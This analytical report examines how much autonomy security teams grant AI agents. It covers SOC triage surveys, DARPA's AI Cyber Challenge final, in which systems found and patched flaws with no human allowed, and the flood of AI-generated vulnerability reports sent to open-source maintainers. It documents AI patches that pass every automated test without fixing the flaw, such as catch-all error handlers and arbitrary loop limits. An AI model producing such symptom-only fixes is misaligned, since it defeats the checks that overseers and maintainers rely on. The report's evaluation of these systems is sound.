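What customers use is closer to what vendors offer than the marketing suggests. A customer who reviews every verdict from CrowdStrike's or Google's triage agent may not have built the step that closes alerts automatically. A team that insists on reviewing every verdict can't use Microsoft's agent as Microsoft designed it.

Survey respondents often say they are cautious because AI doesn't explain its output well enough. Darktrace found that 74% are limiting AI's autonomy until its output is easier to explain, but 89% in the same survey said they already have good visibility into its reasoning. They may want even better visibility, or explainability may be an easy reason to give when nobody has checked how often the AI is right. Prophet's respondents named data privacy (44%) and explainability (41%) as their main concerns, ahead of accuracy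 (32%), but they were asked about barriers to adopting AI, so their answers don't show why teams that have adopted it still require approval.

There is better evidence that users have seen the AI make mistakes. About two-thirds of Bromiley's respondents said AI had misled their team at least once in the past year, and 9% said it had happened more than 20 times. Among Prophet's AI users, 22% said the AI agrees with an experienced analyst only 50 to 69% of the time. Elastic's agents had about the same agreement rate when its analysts gave up on the summaries. A team with such an agent should review every verdict.

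Some teams may even be less careful than their own agreement rates justify. Only 30% of Prophet's AI users reported agreement of 90% or more, but 43% don't require review of every verdict. So at least 13% let some verdicts through without review even though agreement is below 90% or they don't measure it. That is only about 13 teams, so the estimate is uncertain, but it doesn't look like the industry is being too cautious with reliable agents.

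Among Bromiley's respondents, 49% are confident in AI decisions without human involvement for classifying threats, 37% for incident response and only 30% for confirming that a threat is real. Some would apparently trust AI to respond to a threat but not to confirm that it is real. Low confidence in confirming threats makes sense when attacks are rare, but it should also lower confidence in automatic response.

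Immaturity is probably the main reason teams still require human approval. Among the AI users in Bromiley's survey, 54% were still piloting or in early production, and organizations seldom measure the error rates they would need to justify removing an approval gate. Only 25% track recall, the share of real threats that the AI catches, and 17% track its false-positive rate.

Full review also limits how many alerts a team can cover. The average organization in Prophet's survey leaves 28% of its alerts uninvestigated, and 60% of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved material. For the uninvestigated alerts, the realistic alternative to an unreviewed AI verdict is no verdict. A team could keep full review for the alerts its analysts already handle and let the agent work alone on the rest, escalating whatever looks suspicious. That would add coverage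 without removing any existing check, as long as the escalations don't crowd out other work.

Prophet could use its existing survey data to test whether teams give more autonomy to more reliable AI. It asked the same teams how often the AI agrees with their analysts and what they let it do, so it could publish what teams allow at each level of agreement. If teams with 90% agreement grant the AI no more authority than teams with 60%, something other than accuracy is holding them back.

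## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge: finding and patching with no human allowed

According to the surveys, most SOCs that run AI still want a person to approve its actions. The US defense research agency DARPA tested finding and fixing software flaws without human help in its AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC). In the final, whose results DARPA announced in August 2025, seven competing programs spent about 143 hours searching real software for flaws and writing patches, and their teams could not intervene. DARPA calls such a program a cyber reasoning system (CRS).

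The systems worked only on copies of real projects and sent their patches to the organizers for scoring, so no patch could reach the projects themselves or anyone's servers. The final therefore tested finding a flaw, proving it, reporting it and writing a patch, but not merging or deployment. It is good evidence of what these systems could do alone in 2025, but it doesn't show what a maintainer would let them do.

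### The rules of the final

*ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's technical report, describes DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge as the forerunner of the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC). In that earlier contest, which ended in 2016, systems attacked and repaired simplified programs on an artificial computer architecture. AIxCC began in 2023 with real open-source software and commercial language models. A semifinal in August 2024 cut the field from 42 teams to seven.

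*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed account of the final. Its authors include organizers and members of three finalist teams, among them the winner, and they had access to the teams' code and the organizers' database. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credits. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on the winner's patching software, teams could not interact with their systems after deploying them. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that finished second, says the rules strictly prohibited human interaction. The systems had no internet access beyond approved language models and the resources they needed to build.

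The organizers prepared 53 challenge projects but scored only 48, because the other five had no fuzzing harness. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs until one makes it fail, and a harness is the small program that feeds those inputs to the code. The scored projects came from 24 open-source repositories, including the download tool curl and the network analyzer Wireshark. The organizers planted 63 flaws in them, most of them new flaws modelled on historical ones, so that a language model couldn't have seen the answer in training.

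Each challenge imitated an event in ordinary development. In a full scan, a project had just released a new version, and the system had 12 hours to search all its code. In a delta scan, a developer had just merged a change, and the system had six hours to find what the change had broken. The organizers also sent out 13 warnings like those from static-analysis tools, which inspect code without running it. The systems had to tell the eight valid warnings from the five false ones.

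### How the scoring treated mistakes

| Submission | What it contains | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability (PoV) | An input that makes the program fail | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | A fix that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| Report assessment | A judgment that a static-analysis warning is valid or false | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle | A link between the proof, patch or warning that concern one flaw | −7 to 7 |

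The scoring weights reflected how much work each submission saved a developer. A patch was worth three times as much as a proof, and a wrong bundle lost points because it would send a developer to the wrong place. Proofs, patches and assessments lost value over time, falling to half for those submitted at the last minute.

The organizers then reduced a team's total on each challenge according to its accuracy there. Team Atlanta, the winner, gives the multiplier as

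1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of the submissions that were correct. At 90% accuracy the loss is negligible, at 50% it is about 6%, and at 40% about 13%.

An occasional wrong guess therefore lost few points. Suppose a system has earned 6 points with one correct patch and is unsure about a second. If it sends the second patch and that patch is wrong, r falls to 0.5 and the 6 points become 5.6. If the patch is right, the total could rise to 12. Early in a challenge, a patch with a 10% chance of being right is worth sending, though nine out of ten such patches would waste a maintainer's time. Guessing in bulk lost many more points, since three wrong patches for each right one would take away almost a third of the total.

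For the final, the organizers also dropped the semifinal rule that a system had to prove a flaw before it could score for patching it. Instead, they tested each patch against the proofs from all seven teams, so a system could earn points for fixing a flaw it suspected but had never triggered.

### One repair cycle

One target, the proxy program shadowsocks-libev, had five planted flaws in a single function that parses JSON. Each made the function read past the end of a block of memory. A system would first need an input that triggers one of the flaws, which it could get by fuzzing or by asking a language model to construct it. The organizers' builds included checking code that stops the program at the bad read and reports the function and line.

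The next step is root cause analysis, since a program may crash far from the mistake that caused it. Four of the seven systems gave this job to a separate agent, and three of those compared several crashing inputs to see what they had in common. A language model then searches the project's code and writes a patch, which in this case would probably check the remaining length before each read.

The system applies the patch and rebuilds the program. If the build fails, the system sends the error message back to the model, which tries again. Rebuilding can be slow. Wireshark has almost five million lines of code and takes about eight minutes to build, so two teams stored the results of earlier builds.

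The system then replays the proof against the patched program. If the program still crashes, the new crash report goes back to the model too. If it doesn't, six of the seven systems run the project's own tests to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

Most systems replayed only some of their proofs during this loop and more of them before submission. Four also computed the smallest set of patches that covered all known proofs, because a separate patch for every crash would have produced duplicates and lost points. In shadowsocks-libev, three systems fixed some of the five flaws without a proof for them, because the model found the same pattern elsewhere in the function and fixed every instance.

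### Three ways to build a system

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, built redundancy into its system, Atlantis. It had three bug-finding systems that shared as little as possible. One left the target's build process unchanged, while another depended on heavy changes to it, so a project that broke the second would probably not break the first. For patching, Atlantis combined six agents the team had built with two existing coding agents, and stopped as soon as any of them produced a patch that passed.

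Trail of Bits took the opposite approach with Buttercup. Its engineers split the work into fixed steps and used language models only where conventional tools fell short. For each patch, one agent identified the root cause, a second chose a repair strategy, a third wrote the code and a fourth analyzed any failures. The team avoided expensive reasoning models because it expected mid-priced ones to be good enough for well-defined steps. Roblox's engineers later chose a similar fixed sequence for their own security agents.

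Theori, a company with researchers in the United States and South Korea, let its agents decide much more. Its system, RoboDuck, kept a list of suspected flaws found by language models and static analysis. All other work started from that list, with agents trying to prove each suspected flaw, patch it, or match it to one of the organizers' warnings. An agent writing a patch could also ask a second agent about the code.

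Atlantis scored 392.8 points, Buttercup 219.4 and RoboDuck 210.7. RoboDuck was the cheapest per point, at $151 against $181 for Buttercup and $263 for Atlantis. It was also the most agentic design, and would have come second without the accuracy penalty. Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the program manager's award-ceremony slides, lists component scores that add up to 227.0 for Theori's RoboDuck and 220.0 for Trail of Bits' Buttercup before the penalty.

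### Checks in place of approval

With no person to approve patches, each team had to program its own conditions for submitting them. These conditions are clearest for patches to flaws that the system hasn't proved. These patches can't go through the replay step, so there is little evidence that they fix anything. Three systems wrote them anyway but held them back for a while.

| Team | Condition before a patch went in | Patches counted | Correct |
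|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | A proof, replayed without a crash | 37 | 84% |
| Trail of Bits | A proof, replayed without a crash | 24 | 79% |
| Theori | Without a proof: at least 45 minutes' wait, and success with proven patches first | 63 | 32% |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | Without a proof: not before half the time had passed | 60 | 23% |
| Shellphish | At least an hour's wait, and five minutes of fuzzing on the patched program | 11 | 100% |
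| 42-b3yond-6ug | A proof; new patches chosen once an hour | 4 | 75% |
| Lacrosse | Without a proof: only 30 minutes before the deadline | 3 | 33% |

Waiting makes sense under these rules because a proof may turn up in the meantime, and the team loses at most half of the patch's points by delaying. Theori's second condition lets the system use unproven patches only after its proven ones have done well. That is close to what SACR calls proven authority, except that the track record here is a few hours old.

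The teams with the most permissive rules had the least accurate patches, but the table can't show that unproven patches were the cause. Zhang and colleagues trace the low figures for Theori and Fuzzing Brain to bursts of bad submissions on one or two challenges, probably because parallel agents sent patches without enough checking for duplicates. But Team Atlanta also credits Theori with three correct patches submitted without proofs, probably for the three real flaws in Java programs that Carney's slides list as patched that way.

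Atlantis could also write patches without proofs, but the team switched this off after debating it and testing it on an internal benchmark. The team later cited the multiplier to support that choice, calculating that Theori kept about 90% of its points while Atlanta kept 99.99%. The calculation overstates Theori's loss, which was actually 7.2%, because it applies one accuracy rate to the whole competition, while the organizers applied the penalty to each challenge separately.

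The teams had to decide which static-analysis warnings were real, as analysts do with alerts. A proof at the right place in the code confirms a warning, but the lack of one doesn't refute it, since the system may have failed to trigger the flaw. Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits and Fuzzing Brain therefore never called a warning false, and withheld judgment when they had no matching proof. Trail of Bits and Fuzzing Brain gave no wrong answers this way, but Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, matched proofs to two of the five false warnings. Two teams that asked a language model to judge each warning could answer all 13, and got ten and nine right.

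### What the seven systems achieved

The published success rates changed after the ceremony. CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* reports the original figures, 77% of the planted flaws found and 61% patched. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) now gives 86% and 68%, with an editor's note that explains why. The organizers had first counted 70 planted flaws and on review counted 63. The numbers found and patched stayed the same:

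| | Number | Of 70 flaws | Of 63 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 54 | 77% | 86% |
| Patched | 43 | 61% | 68% |

Two checks support the recount. Zhang and colleagues list the flaws by project, and the list adds up to 40 in C programs and 23 in Java programs, or 63 in total. Their analysis of patches also confirms that the competitors fixed 43. Two baseline agents that they tested separately fixed 36 of the 63 flaws. The competitors fixed all but nine of those, plus 16 that the baselines didn't, which makes 36 − 9 + 16 = 43. Both checks use the organizers' own data, so they show that the figures are consistent but not that every judgment behind them was right.

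DARPA's page still has one error. It says that the teams patched 68% "of the vulnerabilities identified", but they patched 68% of all planted flaws and 80% of the 54 they found.

These figures also pool all seven systems, so a flaw counts as found if any of them found it. Buttercup alone found 28 flaws and patched 19. Atlantis submitted 31 correct patches, which would cover about half of the planted flaws. Someone using one system should expect results closer to those than to 86% and 68%. At the semifinal, the pooled rates were 37% for finding flaws and 25% for patching them.

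The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18, six in C programs and 12 in Java programs. Maintainers independently found and fixed one of the C flaws during the same period. The teams patched 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C flaws. Zhang and colleagues, who had more time to sort the submissions, count 25 unplanted flaws and 12 patches. Most of the Java flaws they count let an input make the program run out of memory or stack space, which can crash a service but normally doesn't let an attacker in.

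The teams took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, down from two hours in the semifinal. This counts only the time up to submission, so it excludes any human review.

DARPA's cost figure, about $152 per competition task, is harder to interpret. Carney's slides define it as the cost of each success, meaning a proof, patch, assessment or bundle. They also give total spending of $359,000, enough for about 2,360 successes at $152 each. Zhang and colleagues' accuracy data imply only about 430 correct submissions after removing duplicates, or more than $800 each. Duplicates may explain the gap, since Lacrosse alone sent over 1,200 proofs for a single flaw. Dividing total spending among the 99 correct patches gives about $3,600 each, including the search for the flaw. That is more than 20 times the advertised figure, though it may still be cheap for a fix to critical software.

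### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

Team Atlanta says that a patch that survives the replay is only "likely correct". For example, wrapping an entire Java program in code that catches every error will stop it from crashing on a certain file without fixing the flaw. *PatchIsland* reports that the organizers therefore checked submitted patches by hand after the competition.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often the problem occurs. They tested Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, and MultiRetrieval, a simple patching agent taken from Atlantis. Each agent got a working proof and crash report for each of the 63 planted flaws, and several attempts at each. A patch had to build, stop the proof from working and pass the project's tests. Two experts then reviewed the patches that met all three conditions.

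Claude Code produced 53 patches that passed the automatic checks, but the experts rejected 20 of them (38%). MultiRetrieval produced 57, and the experts rejected 26 (46%). That left Claude Code with 33 correct patches and MultiRetrieval with 31, each covering about half of the flaws. A maintainer who only reran the proof and the project's tests would have accepted all 46 rejected patches.

Some of the wrong patches treated only the symptom. Several flaws in PDFBox, a Java library for reading PDF files, caused endless loops, and a common patch added a fixed limit on the number of repetitions. The test file no longer hangs the program, but the mistake in the loop remains, and a long but legitimate document could now hit the limit.

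Other patches changed what the program does. One flaw in commons-compress, a library that unpacks archives, let a malicious archive use links to write files outside the destination folder. A patch stopped this by rewriting relative links as absolute ones, when it only needed to check where each link pointed. The links would then break if a user moved the unpacked folder, but the project's tests passed because they didn't cover this.

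Patches could also be incomplete or introduce new flaws. In the web server library Mongoose, agents patched the original source files named in the crash reports, but the program was built from a separate file that combined them. In the Linux component systemd, a patch stopped memory from being freed twice by deleting a necessary line, which caused a memory leak. In Wireshark, some patches trusted the length stated in a packet, which an attacker can set to any value.

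Most of the finalist systems did better than the baselines. Atlantis got 16% of its patches wrong and Buttercup 21%, though both figures may include patches that failed for more obvious reasons. The comparison is loose because the finalists submitted patches only for flaws they chose to attempt, while the baselines faced all 63. Shellphish's perfect score covers only 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues find that the more accurate systems replayed several proofs, fuzzed the patched program, or asked a language model to criticize the patch. A developer could add all three as software checks that run before a person sees anything.

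In the experiment, expert review cost more than model use. The review took a person-week for each agent, while model use for all of an agent's patches cost $119.53 for Claude Code and $221.69 for MultiRetrieval.

The baselines used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and Zhang and colleagues point to striking advances in models released since. Better models should write fewer wrong patches, but they won't change what the tests can detect, so a project would still need careful human review to find out how many wrong patches were left. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) uses the competition's Java flaws to compare patching designs. Each system receives the proof, the tests and the change that introduced the flaw, so the task is easier than in the final, where a system had to find the flaw first.

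### Why the most reliable system won

Atlantis scored nearly 80% more than the runner-up. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to stability. Atlantis kept scoring through all seven phases of the final, while Buttercup stopped gaining points after the third phase and RoboDuck after the fourth.

Wireshark was the likely trigger for both. Its 47 harnesses took up about 20.9 gigabytes each once built, almost a terabyte in all, which could fill the disks of a system that didn't delete files it no longer needed. Lacrosse's central scheduling machine ran out of memory and never recovered. 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points to a bug in its submission code, though it had found more than almost any other team. Shellphish set its model budget incorrectly. Even Atlantis silently failed on every challenge from POI, a Java library for office documents. Some of these causes are hypotheses,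 because the teams chose which logs to send and the logs weren't designed for diagnosing failures afterwards.

Atlantis had a rule in its code that skipped patching for any file with "fuzz" in its path, to keep it from "repairing" the harnesses. Hours after submitting the final version, the team found that the organizers had put "ossfuzz" in the names of the test projects, so the rule would have blocked every patch. The team fixed it just before the deadline. The scored projects turned out not to use the prefix, but the team couldn't have known that, and no one could have intervened later.

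According to Zhang and colleagues, the planted flaws weren't especially hard. Plain fuzzing could find 34 of the 63, and a single baseline patching agent could fix about half. They estimate that a system that did only this basic fuzzing and patching, reliably and at full scale, would have finished in the top three.

This affects what we can learn from the final about human oversight. An engineer allowed to clear a full disk or restart a crashed machine, but with no say over patches, would probably have changed the ranking more than a patch reviewer. The accuracy penalty did decide second place, dropping Theori behind Trail of Bits. But for most teams, the ban on human contact hurt mainly by removing routine maintenance, which any company running such a system will provide anyway.

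### After the competition

DARPA required the finalists to release their systems openly. Four of the seven teams did so on the day of the announcement, and the others followed. DARPA and its partner ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency, added $1.4 million in prizes, $200,000 for each team, for integrating the systems into software that critical infrastructure depends on. According to CyberScoop, teams had to demonstrate a deployment to earn the money. Team Atlanta gave $2 million, half of its prize, to a Georgia Tech laboratory, partly to keep running Atlantis on open-source projects. Trail of Bits released a version of Buttercup that runs on a laptop.

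Adoption of the systems lagged behind their publication. More than half a year later, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) called all seven "largely unusable outside their original teams" in *OSS-CRS*. Atlantis, for example, needed more than 20 cloud machines and a competition environment that the organizers had since shut down. The judgment is too harsh for some of the others, since by the paper's own count three teams had released standalone versions and a fourth had written a guide to running its system locally. Chin and colleagues were also offering a replacement, a common framework for running such systems on one machine.

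They moved the bug-finding parts of Atlantis into that framework, which took one to about four days per part. They then ran the system on eight open-source projects, with 24 hours and $50 of model credits for each. It found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity. For each bug, it wrote a patch, rebuilt the program, replayed the proof of the bug and ran the tests, much as in the final.

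After that, the researchers reviewed every patch by hand before they sent it to a maintainer. Several of them had been on Team Atlanta, which had won a contest that allowed no such review. A wrong patch lost a team a fraction of a point in the contest, but here it would have wasted a volunteer's time and lost the researchers some credibility. The researchers don't report how many patches the review stopped, which would have helped others decide whether to keep human review. When the paper appeared, maintainers had fixed three of the ten bugs, confirmed a fourth, and not yet replied about the other six.

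People also took over the real flaws found in the final. Kudu Dynamics, the company that ran the competition, worked with two open-source security groups to contact each affected project privately, share proof of the flaw and advise on a fix. The systems had finished their part in 143 hours, but Zhang and colleagues describe the human work as still going on many months later, in 2026.

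## Reporting vulnerabilities found by AI

Outside DARPA's contest, maintainers have to work out whether a reported flaw is real. Companies now let AI agents search for flaws and prove them with little supervision, but the best-known programs began by having a person check each finding before reporting it. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sent thousands of reports without an independent check.

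An agent searches a copy of the code on its operator's computers, so if it suspects a flaw that isn't there, the operator loses only some computing time. Requiring approval for each suspicion would force a person to review thousands of guesses while preventing almost no harm. But a report takes up someone else's time, can't be unsent, and gives one more person the information needed to exploit the flaw.

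### From candidate to report

Microsoft's MDASH, short for multi-model agentic scanning harness, uses more than 100 specialized agents. The Hacker News' *Microsoft's MDASH AI System Finds 16 Windows Flaws Fixed in Patch Tuesday* (2026) describes its stages:

1. *Scan.* The system reads the code and works out where an attacker could get in. "Auditor" agents then examine those places and flag possible flaws, called candidates.
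2. *Debate.* A second set of agents tries to refute each candidate. One that survives becomes more credible.
3. *Removal of duplicates.* The system groups candidates that describe the same flaw.
4. *Proof.* Further agents try to show that the flaw is real, for example by building an input that triggers it.

For the 256-byte flaw from the first section, an auditor would flag the unsafe copy, and a debater would check whether an earlier function already rejects long files. If none does, a prover would build the file with a stated length of 10,000. A person would then check the result and report the flaw privately to the maintainer.

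Other companies use similar designs. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) recommends using one model to find flaws and a different one to check them, so that the second doesn't share the first one's blind spots.

MDASH demonstrates an exploit only where possible, according to MeriTalk's *Microsoft Offers Government Access to AI Security Scanner*, so it doesn't prove everything it reports. Even a proof shows only that something happens, and a checker has to know what the software is for to judge whether it matters. In Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*, GitHub security researcher Peter Stöckli gives the example of a library function that runs commands. The function may be working as intended, and is a vulnerability only if running commands is an unintended side effect.

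This makes checking slow. In a study of networking software by the security company Forescout, automated analysis took about 10 hours and validation about 80 more, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026). The researchers confirmed 99 of 312 candidates.

Microsoft's results leave out the numbers needed to judge how much checking MDASH requires. The system found 16 Windows flaws that Microsoft patched in April and May 2026, but iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs* notes that Microsoft published neither a false-positive rate nor the number of candidate flaws behind those 16. In a separate test on one unreleased driver, MDASH found all 21 planted flaws with no false positives. This good result on one small target may not carry over to millions of lines of ordinary code.

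An organization that scans its own code doesn't have to report the vulnerabilities to outside maintainers. Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes how the foundation scanned 230 of its own repositories in three days in August 2026 with an Anthropic model, then passed the findings to its projects through its usual disclosure process. Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* reports that GitHub is testing an on-demand scan that uses MDASH and puts the results in the customer's own list of alerts. In both cases, the organization that pays for the scan also has to deal with its mistakes.

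### The human check from 2024 to 2026

In November 2024 Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a memory flaw in a development version of the database SQLite, and that the developers had fixed it the day they received the report. In August 2025 Google announced the agent's first batch of 20 reported flaws. It said the agent had found and reproduced each one without human help, but that an expert checked the reports before they went out.

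XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, described its AI agent's findings as fully automated, but said its staff reviewed them before submission to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools. HackerOne is a platform where companies invite outsiders to report flaws, often for a reward known as a bug bounty. The agent reached the top of the platform's US leaderboard in June 2025. It had made about 1,060 submissions, of which companies had resolved about 130 by then.

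The numbers grew much larger in 2026. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives security researchers access to the company's strongest models to find and fix flaws, and Anthropic also scans open-source software itself. According to The Hacker News, OpenAI's Daybreak is a comparable effort to find, validate and fix flaws faster. Anthropic's program has the most detailed public record.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026), a policy last updated on March 6, commits the company to several things:

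- A human researcher has generally reviewed and confirmed every finding that Anthropic reports.
- Reports carry a label saying that AI found the flaw, and include a suggested patch where the tools produced one.
- Anthropic doesn't send one project a large volume of findings without first trying to agree on a pace.
- It aims to publish details after 90 days or once a patch is out, whichever comes first. Maintainers close to a fix may get 14 more days.
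- For critical flaws that attackers are already exploiting, the target is seven days.
- After a patch, it generally waits 45 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install it.

The May figures below come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Coopersmith (2026) quotes the same numbers for reports and patches in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (2026).

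| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

By November the outside firms had reviewed about 17% of the candidates and confirmed far more flaws than Anthropic had reported through them. Of the 5,087 reports, 1,862 had gone through the firms. Anthropic had sent the other 3,225 (63%) directly to maintainers without the same independent check, and warns that these may contain false positives.

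According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything in bulk. The dashboard, however, lists such requests as only one of the reasons for direct reports. The word "generally" in the March policy leaves room for exceptions, but by November the exceptions outnumbered the reports that followed the rule.

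Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner on October 8. The service regularly scans projects that sign up and sends them the results without human review. Anthropic says its capacity to validate findings by hand is the bottleneck. It also argues that AI reports have improved, citing the models' success rate on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, which rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

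The scanner includes some protection for maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* that unvalidated findings don't start the 90-day clock. In a test of 97 findings, 85 met the criteria, 11 were duplicates and one was invalid.

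Signing up for the scanner is similar to approving a class of containment actions in advance. The maintainer agrees once to receive unchecked reports and then has to check them. That seems fair when the maintainer knows roughly how many reports will arrive and how many will be wrong. It doesn't justify sending unchecked reports to maintainers who haven't signed up.

### How many flaws were fixed

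VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, disputes how much the program has achieved. According to Infosecurity Magazine, VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of findings for a November 9 report. Of the ledger's 7,349 entries, he counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. He found that 217 of the remaining 5,276 had been fixed, while Anthropic's figure is 629.

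Both counts could be accurate. Anthropic reveals the details of a ledger entry only when its disclosure window closes, so recent fixes may be missing from Garrity's count. Some maintainers also fix a flaw without publishing a notice. In May, according to SecurityWeek, Anthropic said it was probably undercounting patches for this reason and used Claude to look for them. Even by Anthropic's figure, maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws reported to them. Many of the reports were recent, though, because Anthropic had added 4,613 entries to the ledger since September.

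Garrity also questions the 94.2% true-positive rate. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts duplicates as true positives, along with flaws that a maintainer is unlikely to fix. The rate measures how often Claude is right about a bug, but not how often a report is useful.

Infosecurity Magazine makes the opposite error by describing the 5,276 entries as validated. The entries include nearly all of the reports that Anthropic sent, so most of them went out without the firms' review.

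Three of Anthropic's totals, including the number of reports sent directly, fell between October and November because the company found that many reports duplicated its own findings and stopped counting them. Maintainers who received two reports of the same flaw still had to read both. The correction may explain why Infosecurity Magazine gives nearly 5,000 unverified reports and the dashboard gives 3,225.

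### The MDASH pilot

In November 2026 GitHub, which hosts many open-source projects, and its owner Microsoft announced the results of a pilot that put much more human work into each report. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe turning thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects.

*開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, describes a trial in which Microsoft and GitHub suggested fixes to open-source maintainers. A Microsoft security model called MAI Cyber made the first scan, and GitHub Security Lab, which looks for flaws in open-source software, removed the duplicates. Seven researchers at Microsoft's FORGE Lab then checked the rest by hand, confirmed which flaws were real and worked out a fix for each one before the maintainers received anything.

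The projects were AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty, which had all received money from a GitHub fund for open-source security. By November 15 their maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws and included 14 of the fixes in official releases.

The researchers spent about two days per project on manual checks. That is about an hour per report sent if one person worked two working days, or almost seven hours if all seven researchers did. Some of that time went on findings that were never reported. Neither account gives the number of findings left after duplicates were removed, which would show how much of the filtering people did.

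Maintainers fixed 56% of the flaws reported in the pilot, compared with 12% in Anthropic's program. The pilot sent about 16 reports to each project and Anthropic sent an average of seven or eight, so a lighter load doesn't explain the pilot's higher rate. The suggested fixes probably helped. But the six pilot projects had all received funding and agreed to take part, while Anthropic wrote to 680 projects in very different conditions. A fair test would report similar flaws to similar projects, with a checked fix attached to half of the reports.

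GitHub Security Lab follows the same rule. Stöckli told Help Net Security that a person validates every report, that each one includes a proof of concept, and that the team generally leaves out less serious flaws. The researchers usually send reports from their own accounts, answer questions and help to test the fix. He credits this combination for a fix rate of 95%, though he doesn't say how many reports that covers or over what period. Leaving out less serious flaws probably also raises the rate, because maintainers are more likely to fix serious ones.

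Stöckli also says the lab tries to deal with the agent's false positives itself. This limits how many reports it can send without hiring more people.

### What maintainers have done about it

Complaints about AI-generated vulnerability reports began when most of the reports were wrong. According to heise online's *To the point of burnout*, Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation feared in late 2024 that they would burn out the volunteers who handle them. He argued that projects should treat such reports as malicious, even if the sender only wanted to save work. He suggested defences including puzzles that block automated submissions, limits on the number of reports, and publishing the senders' names.

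The problem grew when agents began sending reports themselves. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes how OpenClaw, an open-source agent, lets almost anyone search projects for bugs and submit the results automatically. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week, and said some now get hundreds at once. Many senders can't answer a maintainer's questions about the reported flaw. These senders have no approval gate, and many are private individuals not covered by any company policy.

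curl, a data transfer tool that many other programs depend on, ended its bug bounty in January 2026 because it was receiving so many poor reports. In February its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, said early data suggested the change might not make much difference. Sending an AI-generated report still takes almost no effort, so people looking for credit or practice have little reason to stop.

By November, Stenberg had also received 45 reports about curl from Anthropic and had analyzed 34 of them, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Nineteen of the 34 (56%) weren't vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low severity. The 56% is far higher than the 6% that the outside firms rejected, though curl may get a larger share of wrong reports than most projects because people have searched it for years. The two figures also come from different samples, and a maintainer considers whether a bug threatens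 anyone, while the firms judge only whether it is real.

Some projects refuse AI reports altogether. The forum software NodeBB pays only for work that submitters did themselves, according to The Hacker News' *NodeBB Patches Eight AI-Found Flaws Exposing Admin Access and Private Chats* (2026). Yet AI agents run by Aikido Security found eight real flaws in NodeBB in a six-hour review, including one that let an ordinary member open the administrator's dashboard. A rule based on who or what found the flaw is easy to state, but it would have excluded all eight. Requiring a working proof and a person who can answer questions would exclude most bad reports and still accept these eight.

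GitHub has added tools that fit this second approach. Stöckli lists limits on how fast people can submit reports, structured forms, and better ways for maintainers to automate sorting. Evans (2026) reports in *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* that researchers were using GitHub's private reporting channel at record scale by the end of November.

Maintainers increasingly want a fix as well as a report. One of Netty's maintainers told the pilot's organizers that the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to repairing them, which depends on the limited time of the people who know the code. An ImageMagick maintainer said that understanding a report used to take 30 minutes to an hour before repairs could start, and that the pilot's reports made this much quicker.

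A suggested fix can also add work. The experiment on the DARPA flaws showed that a patch can pass every automatic check and still be wrong, so a maintainer who receives an unchecked patch has to review both the report and the patch. The patch may also be harder to judge because it looks finished.

### Whether to drop the check as false reports become rarer

As the agents improve, a person who checks their findings spends more time confirming what was already right. Whether the check saves time overall depends on three quantities. Let q be the share of reports that are wrong, m the time a maintainer spends on a wrong report, and f the time a checker spends on each finding. The check saves time if

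q × m > f

Forescout spent 80 hours on 312 candidates, so f is about 15 minutes. The ImageMagick maintainer estimated 30 to 60 minutes for m, so 45 is a reasonable middle value. With these numbers, the check saves time if more than a third of the reports are wrong.

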